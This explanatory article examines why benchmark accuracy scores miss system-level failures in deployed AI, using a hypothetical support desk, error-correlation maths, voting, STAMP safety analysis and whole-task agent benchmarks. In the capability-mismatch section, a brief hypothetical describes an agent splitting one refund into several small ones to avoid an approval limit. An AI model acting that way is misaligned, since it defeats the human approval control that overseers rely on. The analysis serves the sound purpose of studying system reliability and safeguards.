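# Why accuracy scores miss interaction, escalation and coordination failures in deployed AI

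## What accuracy scores count and what they leave out

Companies, hospitals and public agencies run AI models inside larger systems. A model reads a complaint or a list of symptoms, other software acts on its output, and a person may step in later. Before release, developers usually test the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and publish the result as a percentage. This percentage is a model-level metric, which scores one model's outputs one at a time, so it is not a forecast of how the whole system will perform. A system-level failure is a bad result of the models, tools, people and rules working together, and it can happen whether or not any one part made a mistake.

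### What goes into the number

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines accuracy as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items. It notes that people use this figure to estimate both how well a model did on those particular items ("benchmark accuracy") and how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions ("generalized accuracy"). Generalized accuracy is less certain because the items are only a sample. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

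For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a message is urgent, testers often report sensitivity and specificity as well as accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of urgent messages that the model marks as urgent, and specificity is the share of non-urgent messages that it leaves unmarked. They are useful because a model can have high accuracy even if it misses every rare case. If 10 messages in 1,000 are urgent and a model marks no messages as urgent, its accuracy is 99% and its specificity is 100%, but its sensitivity is zero.

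Accuracy in symbols is short:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

Here N is the number of items, ŷᵢ is the model's output on item i, yᵢ is the answer in the key, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The formula shows most of what the score assumes. It leaves out the inputs, which someone else chose and wrote out before the test began. Each ŷᵢ is a single output, with no follow-up question or second message. Each yᵢ is a right answer that somebody already knows, though two experienced staff members might disagree about a disputed refund. Dividing by N gives every item the same weight, so missing a fraud report lowers the score as much as misfiling a question about opening hours. The score also leaves out whatever a person or program does with the output.

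Sensitivity and specificity repair part of the weighting problem, since they separate missed cases from false alarms. They keep the other assumptions.

Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, worked out how much has to go before accuracy can stand in for fitness for use. They began with the question a buyer cares about, how a model will interact with the people and technology around it, and listed six assumptions that shrink this question to a match rate on test data:

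- only consequences matter;
- inputs and right answers can represent the whole context;
- the input is irrelevant once the model has produced its output;
- a single number can express the impact on everyone;
- all failures are equivalent;
- the test data resemble the data in use.

Feedback loops and "humans-in-the-loop" are excluded at the second step, well before anyone chooses a metric. A team that builds a more realistic test set therefore addresses the last assumption but not the second.

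The same researchers read 200 papers from leading language, vision and medical-imaging conferences between 2017 and 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, and 26 reported error bars. Testing on the same distribution is reasonable for comparing learning algorithms, which was mostly what those papers were for, but it becomes a problem when a developer uses it to decide whether to deploy a model.

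Average accuracy also doesn't show what a model based its correct answers on. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) illustrates this with a well-known case from image recognition. A classifier can label pictures of horses correctly because they contain a photographer's tag, and its average accuracy will be the same as if it had recognized the horse.

Testing has advanced since 2022. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes tests that run over many turns and check the final state of the environment as well as the text. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the test checks the database for the reservation. Benchmarks that score complete tasks like this relax several of the assumptions above. But Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, that benchmarks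 do not currently measure some cases that arise when models are embedded in larger workflows.

### One message at a support desk

A hypothetical customer-support desk illustrates the gap. A sorting model labels each incoming message by topic, such as billing, delivery or account security. An agent reads the labelled message and replies to the customer. A refund tool, which is ordinary software, moves money when the agent calls it. The agent can also escalate a case, which means passing it to a human reviewer to handle.

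An agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps toward a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome and repeats. The sorting model labels once and stops, so it is not an agent. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and determines when the model runs. A trace is the time-ordered record of messages, tool calls and results in one run. An LLM judge is a large language model that labels or scores the outputs or traces of other models. In a multi-agent system, two or more agents share or divide a task. The support desk has one agent, but it would become a multi-agent system if the company added a second to approve refunds.

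A customer writes that the company has charged her twice for this month's subscription and asks for one payment back. The sorting model correctly labels the message "billing: duplicate charge", and a benchmark would give it full marks in every case that follows.

A customer asks for a refund but doesn't think to mention that she cancelled her card last week, and the AI agent doesn't ask. The tool sends the money to the old card, the agent reports that the refund is on its way, and the customer thanks it and leaves. This is an interaction failure, a breakdown between a person and an AI system. The term covers missing information, misread requests and correct advice that nobody uses. Unused advice is a familiar problem in medicine. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, warns that an accurate model may not help patients if their clinicians distrust it.

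A company that waits for complaints would count this conversation as a success because the user said thank you. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of exchanges between people and chatbots. In 79% of the failures they found, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

**The agent fails to escalate a fraud report.** Suppose instead that the customer adds, in her second message, that she never made the second purchase. Company rules send suspected fraud to the reviewer, but the agent refunds the charge and closes the case, and whoever has her card details keeps using them. In an escalation failure, a case that should reach a person does not, or reaches one too late to help. Sending every case to the reviewer doesn't solve the problem. Reid and colleagues describe how repeated approval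 requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, so a desk that escalates too much can end up with a reviewer who nominally checks every case but catches very little.

In another version, the agent asks the tool to refund "the duplicate charge". The tool's developers built it to reverse the most recent payment because they assumed the agent would already have checked which payment was the duplicate. The agent's developers assumed the tool would check. The customer has since bought something else, so the tool refunds that purchase instead. This is a coordination breakdown, in which each component meets its own specification but the components do not work together correctly. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, classes such failures separately because they emerge from the interaction between components rather than from any one component.

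In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot passes a travel request to a booking agent. The request is accurate but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent applies its usual assumption that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Reid and colleagues propose replacing the free text with a form, where an empty "departure airport" field would have stopped the booking and prompted a question.

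It is unclear how often agents at desks like this one fail to coordinate. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to each other by design. When a customer-service system did route a query to a specialist agent, it usually did so once and passed on the whole original message, which left little room for misunderstanding. Cautious design can therefore prevent some coordination failures. It does less to prevent interaction and escalation failures, because forwarding the customer's whole message cannot supply a fact she never wrote down.

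### Model errors, drift and outages

Other things go wrong at support desks too, and they call for different remedies.

Labeling the customer's first message "delivery" would be an ordinary model error. Accuracy scores count errors like this, which anyone can find by comparing the output with the right answer.

Drift is a change in the inputs over time. If the company introduces a family plan with two charges a month, many messages about double charges will no longer be about mistakes, and a sorting model trained on last year's messages will mislabel them. A newly labelled sample of recent messages would show its accuracy falling. But the cancelled card could cause trouble on the first day of service, even with messages just like those in the test set.

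In an outage, a component stops responding or responds too slowly. If the refund tool times out, for example, a simple automatic check every minute will detect it. When the wrong refund was issued, the tool was running normally, and its log would show a successful transaction.

Published schemes classify failures differently. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, group wrong predictions, drift and slow responses at the level of technical components. They place late escalation in the "operational loop", the cycle in which an agent acts and checks its results. A handoff transfers a task, with the information it needs, from one agent or person to another, and they place handoffs that lose information at the level of the network of agents and its governance. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring by what it measures, with separate categories for whether the system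 still works as intended, whether its infrastructure keeps the service running, and how people and the system interact. Both groups accept that the boundaries between their categories are not sharp.

Suppose the support desk agent does escalate the fraud report, but its summary for the reviewer omits the sentence about the unknown purchase. The reviewer sees a duplicate charge that has already been refunded and closes the case. This is an escalation failure, because the person who could have acted never learned that there was a reason to. It is also a coordination failure, because the handoff lost a fact the reviewer needed. Researchers need rules for labelling such cases, and the share of failures they report for each kind depends partly on those rules. Percentages from two studies with different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

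### A strong claim and a weaker one

Critics of accuracy scores tend to shift between two claims. The stronger claim is that model-level metrics carry no information about interaction, escalation or coordination failures. The weaker claim is that good model-level scores are necessary but not sufficient for a working system.

Most of the technical literature defends the weaker claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) concludes that evidence about a model cannot by itself establish the robustness of the deployed system, and recommends treating it as one part of the case. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed. It concludes that checking the components cannot replace checking the system, but neither paper suggests that component checks should stop.

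The title of Vardhan (2026), *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, an opinion article for the IEEE Computer Society, sounds closer to the strong claim than the article's formula, which multiplies model quality by system integrity to get reliability. A very low value for either factor makes reliability low, so model quality still counts. Vardhan gives no figures to support the "most" in the title. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), a study of 150 production incidents, cites an analysis of 705 failures reported by users of three model families, in which 45.7% began in the environment or infrastructure rather than the model. But such faults are more like outages than like a customer forgetting to mention a cancelled card, so their large share is not yet evidence that many failures occur between the system's parts or between the system and its users.

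A desk with a mediocre sorting model might do well if the agent and the reviewer catch most of its mistakes, so an accurate model may not be strictly "necessary". The weaker claim can reasonably mean that nobody can make a good case for a system without knowing how its models perform.

If the strong claim were true, we couldn't predict whether putting a better model into the same system would make these failures rarer. In an approximate test of this, Potts and Sudhof replaced the 2024 responses in WildChat conversations with responses from three newer models. Failure rates dropped substantially, though the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop counts against the strong claim, but not decisively, because their failures include plain wrong answers as well as misunderstandings. To support the weaker claim, we need evidence that systems whose parts score well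 separately still fail often enough to matter.

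## How accurate parts can make an unreliable system

An accuracy score measures how often one part of a system is wrong. Whether the system fails also depends on which cases each part gets wrong, and a single part's score doesn't measure how its errors overlap with another's.

Suppose the support desk's sorting model is right on 90 of 100 messages, and the agent, when developers test it alone, is right on 90 of the same 100. The desk handles a message correctly only if both are right. If they err on the same ten messages, the desk handles 90 correctly, and if they err on different ones, it handles 80. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other, the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. More testing of each part on its own would not narrow the range of 80% to 90%.

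Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, give the general rule for m parts with accuracies p₁ to pₘ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all parts right) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

Nobody can tighten either limit without information about how the errors coincide. The lower limit drops fast as a system gains parts. For example, four parts that are each right 75% of the time may never all be right at once.

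They also measured how far real errors overlap. In one experiment, two agents running the same model worked in sequence on 6,000 generated retail and finance tasks, and ordinary code graded each agent's work. The first agent failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%.

This overlap helps some system designs and hurts others. Both agents succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, while multiplying their separate success rates predicts only 38.1%, so a system that needs both to succeed does better than those rates suggest. A system that uses the second agent as a backup does much worse than they suggest, because the second agent succeeded on only 8% of the tasks that the first had failed. Some of these joint failures happened because the first agent handed over bad work, but Bhardwaj and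 colleagues found the same overlap when agents worked separately.

### Majority votes

A common way to use several models is to ask them all and take the majority answer. If three models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time (all three are right in 72.9% of cases and exactly two in 24.3%). If they all err on the same cases, the majority is right 90% of the time, no better than one model. Its accuracy can even fall to 85%, because the three models make 30 errors per 100 cases, and if exactly two models err each time, the majority is wrong in 15 cases.

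Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 holds that if voters are independent and each does better than chance, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that when something about a case sways all the voters together, the majority is, in the limit of a large group, wrong on exactly those cases where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

A large panel of voters can be less accurate than a small one when the voters tend to get the same messages wrong. Suppose one message in ten has misleading wording, and each voter is right on 95% of ordinary messages but only 45% of misleading ones. Each voter then scores 90% overall. A majority vote of three scores 93.6%, but a panel of thousands scores only about 90%, because it is almost always right on the ordinary messages and almost always wrong on the misleading ones.

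Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged how one sentence relates to another on 1,000 items, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The panel reached 72.0%, and its best single member 71.8%. Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

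effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges at that correlation cannot raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Agreement among the models was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and about one in eleven of those answers was wrong. A support desk that brings in a person only when its models disagree would miss every error of this kind.

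*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on a test of Colombian law, below the best model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote cannot identify which one.

Majority voting sometimes helps. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers that label speakers at city council meetings. All three ran on the same underlying model, but they received their input in different forms and made different mistakes. The majority vote was 87.7% accurate, better than any of the three alone. The number of vendors is therefore a poor guide to how much voting will help. To find out, someone has to run the classifiers on the same cases and count how often they are wrong together.

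The software that combines the votes can fail too. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, write the system's failure probability as

v + (1 − v)Φ

where v is the chance that the voting step itself fails and Φ is the chance that at least two of the three models do. However good the models become, the system cannot fail less often than v. In their trial, three models read chemical-hazard statements from an official register. The weakest failed on 30 of 90 runs, the majority on one and the best model on none. With only nine substances in the trial, Tunctürk and colleagues could not show that the vote was better or worse than the best model alone. They did calculate that a voting step that failed 5% of the time would largely cancel the vote's advantage over the middle model.

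### Chains of steps

In a long task, one bad step can spoil everything after it. If an agent takes 100 steps and gets each right 99% of the time, the chance of a flawless run is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. If a check after every step catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an error, and the chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, about 90%.

People usually justify the 36.6% by assuming that the steps are independent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* uses a weaker condition, that each step has at least a 99% chance of being right whenever all earlier steps were right. Under that condition, 36.6% is a minimum, and the true figure may be much higher. For example, an agent that makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half still averages 99% a step, but 56.6% of its runs are flawless. But an average of 99% does not guarantee the condition. If every run contained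 exactly one error, the average would be the same and no run would be flawless.

The calculation also treats every error as fatal, which is often too harsh because an agent may notice a mistake and correct it. How often it recovers depends on how the first error affects later steps. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate at later steps, although a model in its "thinking" mode stayed fairly steady over 100 turns. The risk may be greater between agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that when agents read each other's output, one invented fact can become an accepted premise for all agents downstream.

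The 90% figure depends on the quality of the check. A check that repairs nine errors in ten but also spoils one correct step in 100 leaves the chance of a flawless run at 33.4%, lower than the 36.6% with no check. This is a realistic worry, since prompting models to reconsider can turn right answers into wrong ones. A checker may also be prone to the same errors as the worker. If it caught only 8% of errors, the rate at which Bhardwaj and colleagues' second agent succeeded where the first had failed, the chance of a flawless run would rise only from 36.6% to 40%.

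Checking every step may be impractical, so *The Ineliminable Anchor* calculates how far apart the checks can be. If each step is right 95% of the time and the designer wants at least an even chance of reaching each check without an error, the checks can be at most 13 steps apart. A 100-step task then needs eight checks. If each check repairs 99% of the faults that reach it, the chance that at least one check lets a fault through is at most 3.8%.

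A single check at the end would lower the chance of failure further, to at most 1%, but only if it could repair the damage from 100 steps as reliably as the damage from 13. It also could not take back a refund that the customer had already spent.

### Escalation when staff are few

An urgency detector at the support desk can have good scores and still leave most urgent cases unread. If 10,000 messages arrive in a day and 100 are urgent, a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of the urgent ones. With 95% specificity, it also flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 messages. Staff receive 585 alerts, of which about 15% are for urgent messages.

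The detector's accuracy is 94.95%. A system that never escalates anything is 99% accurate.

If staff have time for 200 alerts and take them in no particular order, they will read 200/585 of the 90 real ones, or about 31. The other 69 urgent messages include ten that the detector missed and 59 that it flagged correctly for nobody to read. A less sensitive detector could do much better here:

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Alerts | Urgent cases read, of 100 |
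|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalates | 0% | 100% | 99.0% | 0 | 0 |
| First detector | 90% | 95% | 94.95% | 585 | about 31 |
| Second detector | 80% | 99% | 98.8% | 179 | 80 |

The second detector misses twice as many urgent messages as the first, but staff can read everything it sends them. A buyer going by accuracy or sensitivity would not choose it, because the system that does nothing has the highest accuracy and the first detector has the highest sensitivity. The right choice depends on how many alerts the desk's staff can read.

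These figures are for alerts that arrive unranked and are discarded if still unread at the end of the day. If the first detector also scored each alert, staff could start with the highest scores and might reach as many as 90 urgent cases. If unread alerts were kept and staff read them in order of arrival, the queue would grow by 385 a day. After a week, 2,695 alerts would be waiting, and a new one would wait about 13 days. Every flagged case would eventually reach a person, but that wait is too long for a customer reporting a fraud in progress.

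### A loop with no erring part

In every calculation so far, at least one part makes mistakes. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes a system in which no part made a mistake. A colleague of Eisen's tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon and found two new copies, the cheaper priced at $1,730,045.91.

Eisen watched the listing and worked out the sellers' pricing rules. Once a day, one seller set its price to 0.9983 times the other's, just low enough to be the cheapest. A few hours later, the other seller set its price to 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own the book and charged more to cover the cost of buying a copy if somebody ordered one.

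Multiplying the two factors gives 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day and doubled in just under three days. They peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day the first seller dropped its price to $106.23, and the second followed at $134.97. If the prices had started near that level, they would have reached the peak after about 51 daily rounds.

Each program computed exactly the price its owner wanted, so both would have scored perfectly on an accuracy test. Neither factor is dangerous by itself. If the first seller had undercut by 25% instead of 0.17%, the product of the two factors would have been 0.95 and the prices would have drifted down. Eisen pointed out that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. A price ceiling in either one would have stopped the climb, but its owner would first have had to anticipate a competitor using the other rule.

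### Accidents as failures of control

Engineers had met the same problem in more dangerous settings. Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water to the reactor. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and kept the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

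Every component worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety. Engineers can find out how reliably a valve meets its specification by studying the valve alone, but its safety depends on the plant around it, and a valve that is safe in one plant may be dangerous in another. Safety is therefore an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the system as a whole.

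Her theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), begins with constraints, the conditions a system must maintain to stay safe. Controllers, which may be people, software or organisations, enforce the constraints by acting on the process below them, and they rely on feedback to know the state of that process. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, whether because a component failed, something outside disturbed the system, or working components interacted badly.

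At the support desk, one constraint might be that nobody closes a suspected fraud case until the reviewer has seen the evidence. The reviewer is the controller, and the agent's summary is the feedback. When the summary omits the sentence about an unknown purchase, the reviewer makes a reasonable decision based on an incomplete account of the case. An investigator using STAMP would then ask why the reviewer had no other way to see the case, and why the company accepted that design.

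Pan and colleagues describe a similar chain of events in maintenance work. An assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, yet no individual component appears to have failed.

Adding spare components doesn't necessarily help with accidents like these. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software to protect against errors. All the software problems in its flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. The managing system corresponds to the voting step, whose failure probability is v.

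Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to apply STAMP before an accident. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains, analysts decide which losses to prevent, map who controls what, list the control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. An action can be unsafe because it is absent or late, so STPA is well suited to analyzing missing escalations.

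It is less clear how well the method suits AI in general. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) questions whether STAMP's tools need to change for systems that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written procedures. It also warns that the more detailed the analysis, the more likely people are to mistake passing it for being safe. STAMP also produces no failure rates. It can show that the desk could close a fraud case unseen, but somebody still has to count how often this happens.

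### Feedback through the outside world

The two booksellers' programs were linked only through public web pages, with each program reading a page that the other had changed. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, call this a hidden feedback loop, in which two systems influence each other indirectly through the world. Drawing on experience at Google, they give the example of a web page where one system chooses the products and another chooses the reviews. Improving either system changes what visitors click on, which changes how the other behaves. The two systems can even belong to different companies, such as two investment firms whose models trade in the same market.

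These loops are hardest to find when they work slowly. Eisen could see the book's price jump every day, but a model retrained every few months might take years to show a pattern.

Sculley and colleagues also describe direct loops, in which a model affects its own future training data. The support desk could easily create one. Reviewers see only the messages that the urgency detector escalates, and the company might record all the others as not urgent. Of the 100 urgent messages, 90 would then be recorded as urgent and the ten that the detector missed as not urgent. Measured against these records, the detector's sensitivity would be 90 out of 90, or 100%. If the company trained the next version on the same records, the new detector would learn to ignore messages like those ten. To find the error, someone would have to read a sample of the messages that were never escalated.

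### Would better models close these gaps?

Models are improving quickly, and better parts should shrink several of these gaps. Two parts that are each right 99% of the time are both right in 98% to 99% of cases, a range of one percentage point instead of ten. A chain of 100 steps, each 99.9% reliable, succeeds about 90% of the time without any checks. An urgency detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity sends the desk 198 alerts, few enough for staff to read them all and handle 99 of the 100 urgent cases.

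But companies tend to give better systems more to do. If each step is 99.9% accurate, a 1,000-step task is back to a 36.8% chance of finishing without an error. If the improved desk takes on ten times as many messages with the same staff, the detector will send 1,980 alerts, and staff will read only about 100 of the 1,000 urgent cases.

When a system takes the majority vote of three models that are each 99% accurate, it is wrong about once in 3,400 cases if their errors are independent, and once in 100 if they err together. The second failure rate is 34 times the first, whereas at 90% accuracy it would be less than four times. If the models err together, a company that assumes independence will therefore underestimate its failure rate by a larger factor as the models improve, even though failures become rarer.

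Models' remaining errors may also overlap more as accuracy rises. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often on the same wrong answer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises. Question difficulty explained little of the second result. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of expert services, builds on such findings by assuming that progress removes individual errors faster than shared ones. Faulty answer keys could account for some of the measured overlap, since good models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. The two 2025 studies predate the current models, so the trend may have changed.

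Improving one part can make the whole system worse, as Sculley and colleagues point out. If three models vote on 100 messages and each gets a different ten wrong, the majority is always right. Replacing one of them with a model that gets only five wrong halves that voter's error rate. But if one of the other voters gets the same five wrong, the majority's accuracy falls from 100% to 95%.

The same can happen when one model corrects another. If the sorting model often labels account-security messages as "billing", the company might train a second model to move some billing messages back to security. When the supplier later fixes the sorting model, the second model will start moving messages that were already in the right place.

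Better accuracy would not have helped the booksellers or the reactor, because their software was already doing what its owners had asked. A more capable model setting a bookseller's prices might well notice that $1.7 million is absurd for a textbook and stop. But that improvement would come from the model enforcing a constraint nobody had written down, and a test of whether it multiplies prices correctly would not measure that.

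More capable agents may also be harder to predict. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects companies to let agents respond first when their software breaks down, and thinks this will work in many cases. But Hochstein fears that an agent will eventually face a problem it cannot solve, make it worse, and leave people to sort out both the original fault and the agent's attempted repairs. This is a forecast, and Hochstein gives no rates.

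A model's capabilities can also exceed what its safeguards can handle. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, lists any mismatch between a model's real capabilities and its safeguards as a hazard. It proposes requiring the system to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. At the support desk, a new agent could work out how to split one large refund into several small ones and so avoid an approval limit that was adequate for the old agent.

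## Benchmarks that score whole tasks

Many developers now test the assembled system, which makes calculations about how separate parts combine less important. Newer benchmarks give an agent a job, some tools and sometimes a simulated person to talk to, and check whether the job got done. If a fact is lost between two steps and the job fails as a result, the run counts as a failure, even if each step looked good by itself. Such tests are the best reply to the criticism of benchmarks, because testers can count a system's failures instead of estimating them from its parts.

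### A simulated customer and a database

*τ-bench* (tau-bench, for "Tool-Agent-User"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline using databases, software tools and written policies. The agent reads the policy and calls the tools. Another language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced.

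One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop allows one return or exchange per order. To pass, the agent must make exactly one change to the database, returning the bottle and refunding the right card, and its messages must include the figures 54.04 and 41.64, in any wording. The score is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

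A test like this would catch the support desk's refund of the wrong purchase.

τ²-bench later added 114 telecom tasks. As *MUA-RL* (2025) explains, the customer in these tasks can also use tools, so the agent has to guide the customer's actions as well as take its own. In March 2026, Sierra released *τ³-Bench*, which added banking tasks and spoken conversations.

The banking tasks come from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026). The agent has 698 documents to search, and an average task requires about 19 of them and nine or ten tool calls. Some tools appear only in the documents, so an agent that misses the right page cannot use them. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, succeeded on 25.5% of tasks. When Shi and colleagues gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score was only 39.7%. Some agents settled on an early guess about what the customer wanted instead of asking.

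Scores have since doubled. Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent set of runs, with 51.3% at the start of December 2026, less than a point ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The benchmark has only 97 tasks, so the standard error is about five points if each task runs once, which is too large to rank these three reliably. None of them comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and Artificial Analysis may not have run those companies' newest models.

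When the voice tests launched, agents completed fewer tasks by voice than by text. Text agents that could reason before replying succeeded on about 85% of tasks, and those without reasoning on about 54%. Voice agents from three providers succeeded on 31% to 51% with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise and interruptions. Often the agent misheard a letter in a name or email address and could not verify the caller, which made every later step fail. Victor Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, reported in May 2026 that voice agents had closed most of the gap with non-reasoning text agents.

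### Succeeding every time

An agent that handles a request correctly once may get the same request wrong the next time. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Coding benchmarks often use pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits a programmer who can test several drafts and keep one that works, but not a company whose agent issues refunds, because each refund takes effect as soon as it is sent.

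If an agent succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ, then:

pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

An erratic agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has the same average accuracy as a predictable agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails the rest.

| Agent | Average accuracy | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 80% | about 17% | over 99.9% |
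| Predictable | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If 1,000 customers each bring one request from the same mix of tasks, both agents fail about 200 of them, so a pass^8 of 17% does not mean that the erratic agent fails five customers in six. The agents differ in how the company can handle those failures. It can learn which requests the predictable agent fails and send those to staff. The erratic agent can fail on any type of request, but a second attempt would usually work, provided that the first failure was detected and could be undone.

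Nobody knows pᵢ exactly, so testers run each task n times, count c successes, and estimate pass^k as C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If six of eight runs succeed, both runs are successes in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so the task's estimated pass^2 is 54%. Squaring the observed success rate of 75% would give 56%, but that method slightly overestimates pass^2 on average.

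Real agents fall between the two extremes. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8, the rate of success on all eight attempts at a task, was about 25%. With the same single-attempt rate, pass^8 would have been under 2% for an agent with a 61% chance on every task, and 61% for one that always passed or always failed a given task.

The choice of measure can also change which model looks better. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, GPT-5.2 averages 68% on single attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 averages 67%, but Opus completes more tasks in all three attempts (pass^3), 58% against 53%. Opus's pass^3 is 80% on basic tasks but 46% on tasks that involve resolving an ambiguity. Developers still use all-attempts scores for the newest models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI,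 Astra answered 62.5% of questions on a data-analysis benchmark correctly in all five attempts.

In τ-bench, every attempt at a task uses the same customer instruction and starting database. Only the models' wording and choices vary, so pass^k does not measure how well an agent handles different people with the same problem.

### Freelance projects

A database check needs a right answer that someone can write down in advance, which is rarely possible for design work or a report. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the agents' work was at least as good as the human professional's, judged much as a client would. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025.

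Thirteen months later, the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores of 41.3% for that model, 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better models can produce much better results on whole jobs, which is further evidence against the strong claim that we can learn nothing about a system from the quality of its model.

The same table shows Fable 5.2 scoring 89.3% on a test of operating a computer. An agent can therefore be good at using software and still deliver acceptable work on only two projects in five. The two tests use different tasks, so the gap doesn't precisely measure what goes wrong between using software and finishing a project, but it is a good reason not to infer one score from the other.

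### Scores for a model and its harness

A whole-task score measures a model and its harness together. For example, the official harness for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, gives every model the same plain interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly in it. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

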